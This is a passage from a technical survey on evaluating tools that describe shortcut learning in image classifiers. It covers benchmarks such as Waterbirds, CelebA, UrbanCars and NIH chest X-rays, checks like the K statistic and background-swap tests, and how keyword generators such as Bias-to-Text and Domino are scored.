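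The experiments also point to a cue that isn't on the list, the size of the object. Xiao and colleagues trained a model only on objects against black, so it could not have learned anything about backgrounds. It still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. They attribute this to the size of the covered area, which indicates the size of the object. A classifier could use this because vehicles and insects fill different amounts of the frame.

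### ImageNetBG has no labels for the background

ImageNetBG is a benchmark that Yang and colleagues derived from ImageNet-9, and the two are easy to confuse. They train on 183,006 unedited photographs from the nine classes and test on the 4,050 pictures of Mixed-Rand. The test pictures have no background labels, so the only groups are the nine classes, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the worst class. For this reason, *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses ImageNetBG only without group annotations, but uses MetaShift both with and without them.

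This makes ImageNetBG a poor choice for testing descriptions. All its test pictures have a replaced background, so "unusual background" fits those the model gets right as well as those it gets wrong. A tool such as Bias-to-Text, which scores a word by how much better it fits the errors, would give that phrase a score near zero even if backgrounds caused every error. An evaluator who wants to use these pictures should mix Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand and keep a record of which picture came from which version. (Given what Bell and colleagues found on an ImageNet background benchmark, it is also worth checking that the model uses the background at all.)

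### A watermark on cartons

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that used SpRAy, a method that groups heat maps of the image regions behind a model's decisions, to examine a network trained on ImageNet. The network recognised the class "carton" partly by watermarks in Chinese characters. Researchers suspected that models relied on backgrounds before they measured the effect, but nobody seems to have suspected the watermarks. ImageNet's pictures come from the web, and many of the carton pictures probably came from online shops.

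According to *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), 43.8% of the carton training images have the watermark or a web address, which is roughly 500 images if the class is of average size (about 1,200). The paper also uses a second artefact, a grey frame that surrounds 2.8% of the "mountain bike" images, or about 35.

The watermark also affects other classes. *DORA* (2022) looked for unusual internal features in a smaller network and found a cluster of them that responded to Chinese watermarks. The images that most strongly activated these features often made the network predict "carton", "apron", "swab", "monitor" or "broom".

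*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by Zhiheng Li and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-W, a test set that adds the watermark to ImageNet's validation images.

ImageNet's list of known shortcuts therefore grew by accident, and a description's score depends on when it is computed. If a description generator had returned "Chinese characters" for cartons in 2015, a scorer would have marked it wrong. The same output is right today, although neither the model nor the images have changed. Generators have since proposed further ImageNet shortcuts, so the list will probably keep growing.

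Every image in ImageNet-W has the watermark, so the watermark doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers, and a generator needs the unmarked originals for comparison. On ordinary test images, the expected failures are cartons without Chinese characters, but a captioning model describes what is in a picture and will rarely mention that a watermark is missing. A scorer also has to decide whether "web address" counts as a correct description, since the pruning paper groups web addresses with the watermark but ImageNet-W adds only the watermark.

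### UrbanCars and the Whac-A-Mole problem

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how two shortcuts in the same dataset interact. It added watermarks of varying font, size and position to ImageNet-9 and trained one model on pictures with backgrounds, one on pictures with watermarks and others on pictures with both. On test pictures where the cues no longer matched the class, the model trained with backgrounds did worst and the one trained with watermarks did much better. The models trained with both fell in between, because adding watermarks had reduced their reliance on backgrounds, the stronger shortcut.

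UrbanCars, also from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, was designed to have two shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes how it was built. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each picture combines a car, an urban or country background, and an object typical of one of the two settings, such as a traffic light or a cow. Two labels, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups. A description generator has to name both the background and the object to get full marks.

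*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports how much accuracy a model loses after ordinary training when one or both cues point to the wrong label. Subtracting the losses from its accuracy of 98.5% on pictures distributed like the training data gives:

| Cue that points to the wrong label | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 8.3 points | 90.2% |
| Object only | 10.1 points | 88.4% |
| Both | 61.4 points | 37.1% |

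When both cues are misleading, the model is right 37% of the time, and 20.0% in the worst group. If the two losses added up, it would still be right about 80% of the time. The drop is larger because the car alone usually can't outweigh two misleading cues, whereas with only one, the remaining cue also favours the correct answer.

An incomplete list of shortcuts could mislead an evaluator here. Suppose nobody had documented the object and the test set has equal groups. Half the cars on the wrong background then also have the wrong object, so accuracy would be about 64% on the wrong background and about 94% on the right one. The background would seem to explain the 30-point gap, and the evaluator would have little reason to look further. But when the object matches, the wrong background lowers accuracy by only about 8 points. A generator that returned "cow" or "traffic light" would have found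 the missing shortcut and would lose marks for it.

Which shortcut is stronger depends on the measure. The losses above are slightly larger for the object. But when *Peel, Don't Whack* swapped one cue and left the rest of the picture unchanged, the model changed its answer for 22.9% of background swaps and 18.0% of object swaps. An evaluator who ranks a generator's descriptions by importance would need to choose between these measures.

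*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* is named for its main finding, that correcting a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. For example, suppose the background and the object each match the car type in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other. A developer who knows only about the background gives more weight to pictures with mismatched backgrounds, until the background no longer predicts the label. The object still matches the car type in 95% of the reweighted pictures and is now the easiest cue left, so the model has a reason to rely on it more.

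*Peel, Don't Whack* reports a possible example. A correction method called Sebra reduced the loss from a wrong background from 8.3 to 3.8 points, while the loss from a wrong object rose from 10.1 to 14.8. The wrong-object loss varied by about 8 points between training runs, so this is weak evidence on its own. The trade-off isn't inevitable. Another method, ShortcutProbe, reduced both losses to about 3 points, and the paper's own method reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% when given a hand-written list of shortcuts.

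The finding is a good reason to test generators on models with ordinary training. A model corrected for its listed attribute may now depend on something else, and if the dataset lists only one attribute, nobody can score a description of that new dependence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that their benchmark considers only one attribute per dataset.

UrbanCars remains a useful test as models get larger. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models that match pictures with text, without training them on the dataset. Model size correlated with accuracy on ImageNet (0.68) and with worst-group accuracy on CelebA (0.48), but hardly at all with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

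Zhao and colleagues point out that the dataset's added cues always have the same size and position, so a model could learn to check one spot. Small objects may also behave differently from whole scenes as cues. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which tries to undo the influence a cue still has inside a network after it is removed from the picture, worked slightly better on backgrounds than on objects.

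### Chest tubes in X-rays

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, so many X-rays of the condition also show a tube. This shortcut is a side effect of treatment rather than the result of deliberate design or careless data collection.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses the link between pneumothorax and chest tubes to test its description generator on an X-ray collection from the US National Institutes of Health, which has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. The collection's labels cover 14 diseases but not tubes, so Ghosh and colleagues added tube labels using a procedure from earlier research. The classifier does worst on patients who have a pneumothorax but no tube. It also matters most for these patients, because a patient with a tube has usually been diagnosed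 already. A classifier that relies on tubes can therefore have high average accuracy and still be nearly useless in a clinic.

LADDER averages the internal representations of the images the classifier gets right, subtracts the average for those it gets wrong, and searches a collection of radiology reports for the 100 sentences that best fit the difference. A language model then turns the sentences into hypotheses of the form "the classifier is biased toward" some attribute, and LADDER checks whether accuracy is lower on images without that attribute. The reports come from a different X-ray collection, so the retrieved sentences describe other patients, and LADDER uses only their wording.

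A generator has to name the chest tube to get credit here. LADDER is well suited to this because it looks for what correctly classified images have and misclassified ones lack. Bias-to-Text looks for what the misclassified images have, so it would have to describe the absence of a tube. A fair scorer would accept both "relies on chest tubes" and "misses patients without a tube", since they describe the same fault.

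Ghosh and colleagues print four of the retrieved sentences. Three mention tubes, and all four mention fluid in the chest, either as hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together) or as an earlier build-up that doctors had drained. Fluid isn't on the list. The classifier may recognise it directly, or fluid may appear in these sentences only because patients with fluid often have tubes. The tube labels alone cannot settle this, but X-rays that show fluid without a tube could.

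Whether a cue counts as a shortcut is sometimes a medical judgement. Ghosh and colleagues also test their tool on two collections of mammograms, where they treat calcifications, small deposits of calcium, as the shortcut for cancer or abnormality. Radiologists look for them because certain kinds can be a sign of cancer. Unlike a chest tube, which is inserted because of a diagnosis, a calcification can be part of the evidence for one. A generated description of a model as doing worse on cancers without calcifications may therefore be true and useful even though the cue is legitimate.

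Yang and colleagues choose different attributes for similar images. For the X-ray collections MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, they list combinations of race and gender. They also use a mix of the two collections in which 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from the other, which makes the hospital the shortcut. A generator would have to describe how one hospital's X-rays look, which may be hard to put into words.

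### Comparison of the datasets

Some omissions in the last column are better established than others. The evidence for object size in ImageNet-9 comes from an experiment, while fluid in the chest X-rays is only a suspicion.

| Dataset | Origin of the shortcut | Listed attributes | Is each image labelled for it? | Chief known omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds | 1 | Yes | Rarity of waterbirds; the specific kind of land or water |
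| CelebA | Correlation already present in celebrity photographs | 1 (gender) | Yes, with some errors | Length and shape of the hair |
| MetaShift, cat or dog | Tags on existing photographs | 1 (indoors or outdoors) | Yes | Individual objects, such as sofas |
| NICO++, six classes | Search phrases, then a deliberate choice of training images | 6 (one context per class) | Yes | Scenes outside the six contexts, such as trees |
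| ImageNet-9 | Backgrounds in web photographs, which researchers then swapped | 1 | Only through the version an image belongs to | Size of the object |
| ImageNetBG | Same as ImageNet-9 | 1 | No | Which backgrounds cause the errors |
| ImageNet-W | Accidental watermark, which researchers then added to test images | 1 (watermark) | Yes, since every image has it | Other artefacts, such as the grey frame on mountain bikes |
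| UrbanCars | Researchers pasted cars and objects onto backgrounds | 2 | Yes, for both | Fixed size and position of the added object |
| NIH chest X-rays | Treatment of patients | 1 (chest tube) | Yes, through labels added later | Possibly fluid in the chest |

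## Checking that the trained model uses the listed attribute

Suppose an evaluator trains ten classifiers on Waterbirds and four of them ignore the background. A generator that always returns "background" scores ten out of ten against the reference list, while a generator that is right about every model scores six. The evaluator would then prefer the worse generator. To prevent this, the evaluator has to check before scoring whether each model the generator will examine uses the background. Checking one model isn't enough, because two models trained on the same pictures can differ.

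### Accuracy by group

The easiest check is to compute accuracy for each group on images that the model hasn't trained on, because a large network can memorise the exceptions in its training images. The model of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that models with a planted shortcut often classified every training image in the small groups correctly.

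When the planted cue was simple, such as the opacity of a watermark on CelebA faces, the models in that study used almost nothing else. On new images, they were right nearly every time the cue matched the label and wrong nearly every time it didn't, so accuracy averaged over the groups was about 50% and worst-group accuracy was close to zero. A model that partly relies on the background should show a weaker version of this pattern on Waterbirds, with lower accuracy for each label on the mismatched background.

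The evaluator should therefore check which group has the lowest accuracy as well as how low it is. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign of reliance on the attribute, as is usual. It also reports accuracy on the group with the fewest training images, because that group is usually, but not always, the worst. If the attribute agrees with the label in the worst group, the model has a problem that the reference list doesn't describe.

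When groups are small, worst-group accuracy can be low even if the model doesn't rely on the attribute, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups of 144 images, the group size in Liang and Zou's cat-or-dog test, its measured worst-group accuracy will be about 3 points lower on average. The gap is much larger in the version of NICO++ that Yang and colleagues use, where 60 classes and six contexts make 360 groups with about 49 test images each. A model with a true accuracy of 85% on every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy more than 15 points lower.

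### The gap within a label

Comparing groups that share a label removes part of the effect of class imbalance, since a model that favours "landbird" makes more errors on waterbirds in every group. Ravuru and Srivastava use a similar comparison to screen cues with little computation before they rewrite any text. Among examples that contain a cue but don't have the label it predicts, they measure how often the model outputs that label. They then use a one-sided significance test to compare this rate with the rate when the cue is absent.

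The Waterbirds classifiers of Vitry and colleagues misclassified 54% of waterbirds on land as landbirds, but only about 8% of waterbirds on water. With 642 images in each group, the difference is too large to be due to chance. However, Ravuru and Srivastava run their screen on training data, where both rates would be zero for a network that has memorised its training images.

Class imbalance can still change the accuracy gap between backgrounds, even when the background's effect on the model's score stays the same. Suppose a model gives each bird a score and answers "waterbird" when the score is above zero. Waterbird scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for water backgrounds and on 1 for land. The model is right on 98% of waterbirds on water and 84% of those on land, a gap of 14 points. If a shortage of waterbirds in training lowers all these scores by 1,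 accuracy becomes 84% on water and 50% on land, a gap of 34 points.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) indicates that class imbalance can contribute to the accuracy gap between groups. Classes and groups are imbalanced together in the common benchmarks, and balancing the classes alone, without information about the attribute, substantially raises worst-group accuracy. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, 2024) suggests another possible source of the gap. Within a class, the model's internal features are more spread out for small groups than for large ones, which could make images from small groups harder to classify.

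A small gap does not prove that the model ignores the attribute either, because a model can reach a gap of zero by getting worse on the groups where it used to do well (*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, 2021).

### Swapping the attribute

The most direct check is to change only the attribute in the picture. Xiao and colleagues' background gap does this for whole classes of image. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) does it for individual birds. It uses 23,176 composite images, four for each Waterbirds test bird, with the bird's position and size fixed, and measures the change in the model's margin, which is the lead of its original answer over the alternative.

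Their test includes a control that many swap tests lack. Replacing a forest with a lake changes the type of background, but it also changes the colours, the lighting and the edges around the bird. So Sahoo and colleagues also replaced backgrounds with others of the same type, and compared the average size of the two changes:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|d_{\text{swap}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|d_{\text{control}}|}.$$

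For a CLIP model from OpenAI, the ratio was 1.67, so a swap within the same type moved the margin about 60% as far as a swap between land and water. Without the control, an evaluator would have attributed all of the movement to land and water. Part of the same-type movement may come from real reliance on particular scenes, such as bamboo, and part from the pasting, but the ratio doesn't separate the two.

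Sahoo and colleagues also found the expected changes in accuracy when they tested three models with two sets of class names each. Moving a bird to the background that suits its label raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and moving it away lowered accuracy in all 12.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* warns that the result of a swap test depends on how the altered pictures are made, and that a model trained on the same type of alteration will do well on the test without being robust in general. Swaps are harder to make for CelebA, because gender isn't a region of the picture that can be cut out. An image generator could turn a blond woman into a blond man, but it would probably change the hair as well.

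### Comparison with a model trained to ignore the attribute

When swapping the attribute isn't possible, an evaluator can train a second model with a method that discourages using the attribute, then compare the two. If the second model does much better on the worst group, the first was probably relying on the attribute.

Removing a cue has side effects, so the resulting difference in accuracy needs careful interpretation. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) reports lower overall accuracy on all three datasets it tested. It also shows that an accuracy gap between groups can have several causes. On toxic comments, removing the spurious feature reduced the largest gap between 17 groups from 70.1 to 28.4 points, leaving about 40% of the original gap.

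Bell and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistic, which they call $K$:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{ERM})}.$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the test images and labels of the worst group. $M_{ERM}$ is a model trained normally. $M_{RW}$ is the same model trained with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so on Waterbirds a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. With these weights, using the background no longer helps the model during training. $K$ is high when $M_{RW}$ gives the right labels much more probability than $M_{ERM}$ does, and close to zero when reweighting makes no difference.

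The published values are probably averages per image in natural logarithms, given their size. If so, a $K$ of 1.32 means the reweighted model gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability on a typical image in the worst group.

Bell and colleagues tested $K$ by altering the datasets. It rose when they strengthened the correlation between label and attribute in Waterbirds and CelebA. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which makes the shortcut harder to use, and rose when they added noise to the birds, which makes the intended task harder. A measure of the correlation alone would miss both kinds of noise, because the annotations stay the same. Replacing reweighting with another correction method gave almost identical values of $K$ (a correlation of 0.97).

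### Three requirements for a benchmark

$K$ is part of a larger argument about which datasets can be trusted for comparing methods that correct shortcuts. Bell and colleagues noticed that the datasets rank the methods differently; for example, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. They proposed three requirements.

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must produce unequal accuracy across groups. They measure this as the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
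- **Discriminative power.** The dataset must give different methods different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The dataset should agree most with datasets that have a similar $K$, and less as the difference in $K$ grows.

The last two concern ranking correction methods, but discriminative power also matters for description generators. Domino and FACTS tied on Waterbirds and CelebA in tests by Yenamandra and colleagues, so a dataset can pass every check that the model relies on the listed attribute and still be too easy to reveal a difference between two generators.

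The table shows results for the datasets most relevant here, plus two that Bell and colleagues built as checks. The last column is a judgement based on these results, and it applies to the ResNet-50 networks that Bell and colleagues trained.

| Dataset | $K$ | Spread of accuracy across groups (points) | Score descriptions of the listed attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | Yes, for blond faces |
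| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | Only after ruling out class imbalance |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | Yes |
| Citybirds (Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes) | 1.32 | 15.57 | Yes |
| Animals vs. Plants (photographs from Asia and Europe) | 0.22 | 6.47 | No, by design |
| MetaShift, cat or dog | 0.18 | 9.84 | No, unless a swap test shows reliance |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | No |
| NICO++, 60 classes | −0.47 | 11.14 | No |

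Animals vs. Plants is the most useful row for interpreting the others. Bell and colleagues gave it the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but its attribute is the continent where the photograph was taken, which a simple classifier couldn't predict better than chance. Its groups still differ by 6.47 points, about half the spread on Waterbirds. A spread that large can therefore arise without a usable shortcut, probably from class imbalance. MetaShift has a larger spread but a lower $K$, so its groups differ for reasons that reweighting by context hardly affects. These results are for the mildly skewed version of MetaShift, and Liang and Zou's 1% version might well give a higher $K$.

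CheXpert shows the opposite error. Yang and colleagues classify it as having attribute and class imbalance but no spurious correlation, yet its $K$ is slightly higher than that of Waterbirds. Giving every group equal weight also gives every label equal weight, so class imbalance alone can make $K$ high. The method that did best on CheXpert, a class-balanced loss, doesn't use the attribute. An evaluator can separate the two effects by training a third model, reweighted only by label. If it does as well on the worst group as the model reweighted by group, the high $K$ comes from class imbalance rather than the attribute.

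The only groups in ImageNetBG are its nine classes, so $K$ measures whether reweighting the classes helps, and the dataset's values give no information about backgrounds. The spread of 0.65 is suspiciously small even for a difference between classes. With 450 test pictures per class and an accuracy around 85%, chance alone would produce a spread of about 1.7 points, so the figure may describe something else.

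NICO++ has a negative $K$, which means that reweighting lowered the model's performance on its worst group. This version of NICO++ has no built-in shortcut for reweighting to remove. The six-class task of Yenamandra and colleagues does have one and needs its own $K$.

A high $K$ also doesn't show which cue the model uses. Bell and colleagues state that $K$ depends on the availability and quality of the attribute annotations, and it became less able to detect the correlation as they flipped more of them at random. $K$ also depends on which attributes are listed, because they define the groups. It can't be computed for a shortcut that isn't on the list, and it can be high for an attribute that is only correlated with the shortcut. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, groups based on lipstick and four other attributes gave most of the improvement that groups based on gender gave, so an evaluator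 who had listed lipstick would probably have found a high $K$ for it.

A low $K$ may also mean either that the attribute is unimportant or that the reweighted model still uses it. LaBonte found that giving rare classes more weight can lose its benefit as training goes on, leaving worst-group accuracy no better than without the correction. $K$ is undefined if the correlation in the training data is perfect, because a group with no images cannot have a weight. A swap test is better for such data.

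### Reliance in pretrained vision-language models

The values of $K$ above come from ResNet-50, a network from 2015. Many evaluators now start from a pretrained vision-language model, which matches images with text. Such a model can classify without further training ("zero-shot") by choosing the class description that best fits the image, or it can serve as a fixed encoder, with a small classifier trained on its outputs. Results from 2026 show that many of these models still rely on the listed attributes, but some hardly do.

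Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy was 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2. With a linear classifier trained on each encoder's output, it was 61.6% and 67.4%, but it was 24.5% and 21.9% when the training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds.

They also give a likely reason, which is that SigLIP 2 and CLIP represent the background almost separately from the object, so a classifier built on top can give the background a lot of weight or very little. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared each composite's embedding (the list of numbers with which the model represents a picture) with the sum of the embeddings of the object alone and the background alone. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for similar networks trained on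 ImageNet labels.

A model's reliance on the listed attribute depends on the whole classifier, not just the encoder. When Zaazou and Thomas retrained only the last layer on data with balanced groups, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose to 91.3%. Their own method, which trains the encoder to give an object the same representation on any background, reached 92.1%, with an average accuracy of 94.3%. For that last model, "background" is close to a wrong answer, because the unchanged reference list no longer describes much of what the model gets wrong.

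The wording of the class names matters as much as the training. Sahoo and colleagues ran three fixed encoders on Waterbirds, once with the names of the 200 species, which they then pooled into two classes, and once with just "waterbird" and "landbird":

| Model | Accuracy, species names | Worst-group error, species names | Accuracy, two class names | Worst-group error, two class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
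| OpenAI CLIP | 84.5% | 30.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% |
| LAION CLIP | 86.7% | 30.0% | 61.6% | 73.0% |
| SigLIP | 93.8% | 6.7% | 81.4% | 51.2% |

The worst-group errors cover the roughly 90% of images on which each model was most confident. Over all images, the error is probably somewhat higher with species names and slightly lower with two class names, because it moved in those directions as the models answered more images. On the images in the table, SigLIP's worst-group error is more than seven times as high with two class names as with species names, probably partly because "waterbird" contains the word "water", so a picture of a sparrow over a lake fits the text quite well. SigLIP with species names was the only case that failed the researchers' criterion for the swap test, which requires the ratio's 95% interval to lie above 1.5. Its ratio was 1.39, so the background still moved its margin,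 but less than in the other models.

Instructions have a similar effect in models that answer questions about pictures. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, Qwen3-VL reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, and its performance dropped significantly without that instruction. An evaluator who checks reliance with one prompt and runs the generator with another has checked a different classifier from the one whose failures the generator describes.

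The listed attribute may matter less for newer models on CelebA. The best of the 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues tested had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% without training on the dataset, so its accuracy on any other group is at most 10.8 points higher. In contrast, the ResNet-50 classifiers of Vitry and colleagues did about 41 points worse on blond men than on blond women. A generator that returned "men" for the newer model would describe a small difference at most, and perhaps none, since the worst group may not be blond men.

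Newer or larger models are not reliably better, though. On UrbanCars, three sizes of SigLIP 2 with the same training data and image resolution had worst-group accuracies of 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%, from smallest to largest. Across all 194 models, size correlated with accuracy on UrbanCars when both cues agreed with the label (0.52) but much less when both contradicted it (0.16). Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context agrees with the label. Reliance on the cues therefore has to be measured for each model, including each size of the same model.

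### When to drop a dataset and model

An evaluator can test each pair of dataset and model with the same weights and prompt that the generator will get, and keep only the pairs that pass both tests on images outside the training set.

1. **Gap.** For at least one label, accuracy is lower where the listed attribute contradicts the label, and the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above 5 points.
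2. **Cause.** Swapping the attribute changes the model's margin clearly more than a swap within the same type. The criterion of Sahoo and colleagues, an interval above 1.5, is a reasonable default. If nobody can edit the attribute, as with gender in CelebA, a model reweighted by group must clearly beat a model reweighted by label on the worst group.

Both thresholds are conventions, and the evaluator should fix them before looking at any generator's output. The first requires more data than one might expect. With 144 images per group and an accuracy near 80%, the interval for the gap extends about 9 points either side, so only a measured gap above 14 points would pass. If a pair fails for this reason, the evaluator should add test images rather than conclude that the model ignores the attribute.

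When a pair fails because the model doesn't use the attribute, the evaluator can retrain on a more skewed version of the dataset, such as Waterbirds without its mismatched birds. The evaluator can also keep the original model as a negative case and deduct a point from any generator that names the attribute.

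## Scoring whether a description names the listed attribute

Once a classifier has passed the check for reliance, the evaluator compares a reference list that contains "background" with a tool's output, such as "bamboo, forest, woods". Whether the two count as a match depends on the score. Precision@10, the most common score in this field, ignores the words altogether. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for eight tools, seven of which have a Precision@10 of at least 0.90 out of 1 on Waterbirds.

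### How Bias-to-Text arrives at its words

Bias-to-Text, the keyword tool of Kim and colleagues, makes a good worked case because every intermediate step is readable. For each class, it captions the validation images that the classifier got wrong, $D_{\text{wrong}}$, and extracts up to 20 recurring keywords of one to three words. It then compares each keyword $a$ with those images and with the ones the classifier got right, $D_{\text{correct}}$, and discards keywords with low scores. The score is

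$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(a; D) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}), \qquad \text{sim}(a, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} f_{\text{image}}(x) \cdot f_{\text{text}}(a),$$

where $f_{\text{image}}$ and $f_{\text{text}}$ are CLIP's normalised embeddings, so each product is a cosine similarity. Cosines can't exceed 1, so Kim and colleagues must have scaled the scores they print, most likely by 100. For the waterbird class they report:

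| Keyword | What the word describes | CLIP score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| bamboo | land background | 2.85 | 0.29 |
| forest | land background | 2.27 | 0.25 |
| woods | land background | 2.24 | 0.26 |
| species | the bird itself | −0.09 | 0.54 |
| bird | the bird itself | −0.17 | 0.50 |

The last column is a second check on the same words. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups, as the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. A value of 0.29 for "bamboo" means that a random misclassified waterbird scores higher on similarity to "bamboo" than a random correctly classified one about 71% of the time. Across keywords, the CLIP score and the AUROC correlate at −0.95. Both summarise the same similarities for the same images, and neither involves the reference list, so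 their agreement is weaker support than the correlation suggests.

Evaluators will report very different results for the same tool depending on whether they grade its keywords before or after the low-scoring ones are discarded. In Kim and colleagues' appendix, a variant that skips the scoring and takes the 20 most frequent caption words for the waterbird class returns "specie", "person", "saw", "paradise", "wall" and "art", among others. Only six of the 20 describe land vegetation ("tree", "garden", "forest", "wood", "bamboo" and "rainforest"). When Kim and colleagues keep only keywords that score above 1.0, four remain for the class ("bamboo forest", "bamboo", "forest" and "woods"), and all of them describe land.

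The tool also finds other documented problems, though its words rarely match the documentation. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, it returns "illustration" and "drawing". On ImageNet photographs with artificial frost, it returns "window", because the frosted pictures look as if they were taken through a frozen pane. On the cat-or-dog task from MetaShift, it returns "street" and "parked" for misclassified cats, and "room" and "sleeping" for misclassified dogs. A program that compares strings will reject "window" for the frosted photographs, although a person who knows about the frost will accept it.

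The strangest keyword is "seagull", which has the highest score (3.10) of any single keyword for misclassified landbirds. The dataset counts gulls as waterbirds, so no landbird is a gull, apart from labelling errors. ClipCap probably mistook landbirds for gulls because of the water behind them, much as the classifier mistook them for waterbirds. The keyword is wrong about the birds but still indicates the correct background.

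### Opposite words for the same shortcut

For blond hair, Bias-to-Text returns "man", although blond hair goes with being a woman in CelebA. This is because the tool captions only the images that the classifier gets wrong, and blond men have the highest error rate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their keywords are technically the opposite of the biased concept. "Actress" is at the bottom of their ranking, with a score of −1.63 compared with 1.06 for "man", because the blond faces that the classifier gets right resemble actresses.

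Other tools return the cue itself. In *Say My Name*, Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) caption the images that the classifier assigns to a class, correctly or not, and average the captions' embeddings. They subtract what all classes have in common and rank keywords by similarity to the remainder. Landbirds misclassified as waterbirds share a sea background with real waterbirds, so "sea" ranks first.

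| Class | Bias-to-Text | Say My Name |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | woman, makeup, lipstick |
| Waterbird | bamboo, forest, woods | sea, ocean |
| Landbird | beach, water, lake | tree, forest |

"Forest" is a correct answer for waterbirds from one tool and for landbirds from the other. If the reference list pairs "blond" with "woman", a rule that compares words marks Bias-to-Text wrong for answering "man". A rule that accepts any word about gender would fix this, but it would also accept the false claim that the classifier does worse on blond women.

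A better solution is to turn both the list entry and the output into full statements, such as "among blond faces, accuracy is lower for men than for women", before comparing them. To do this, the evaluator must know whether the tool's words describe the model's failures or the cue, and should decide that from how the tool works rather than from which reading scores better.

Converting between a cue and the failures it causes is easy when the attribute has two values, but harder when it has more. In the NICO++ task, the shortcut pairs birds with grass, and five other contexts don't match it. A tool that names cues can describe the whole shortcut in one word, while a tool that names failures has to list all five contexts. The second tool can miss four of them and still have identified the same shortcut as the first.

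### Scores that grade the words

The loosest method is for a reader to look at a table of keywords and judge whether any of them name the attribute. Kim and colleagues do this for their known biases, and so do Ciranni and colleagues. Readers can easily judge words like "window" and "seagull", but they know the answer beforehand, and a long list usually contains something that fits it. Ciranni and colleagues also present their classifiers' accuracies as a test of the keywords. Their Waterbirds classifier is right on 95.7% of the test images where background and label agree and 47.1% of those where they conflict. On CelebA the figures are 92.8% and 68.1%. These accuracies confirm that the classifiers rely on the listed attributes, but they don't test the keywords, because the groups come from the datasets' annotations and the accuracies would be the same whatever keywords the tool returned.

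The *exact-name rate* scores descriptions without a human reader. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced it along with one of the first tools to describe slices in words. The tool clusters validation images using their CLIP embeddings, labels and predictions. It then averages the embeddings in each cluster, subtracts the average for the most common class, and ranks thousands of candidate phrases by how well they fit the difference. The exact-name rate is the share of tests in which the slice's name, or a synonym from the dictionary WordNet, ranks first.

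For natural images, Domino ranked the right name first for 41.0% of the slices caused by a correlation, 34.7% of those that were rare in training, and 39.0% of those with wrong labels. It ranked the name in the top ten for 55.4%, 57.4% and 48.7%, respectively. The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 35%, close to the rate for rare slices, but the relevant figure for shortcuts is 41.0%. The rate counts only the name and its synonyms as correct, so it is unsuited to output more specific than the listed names, such as "bamboo" where the listed name is "land".

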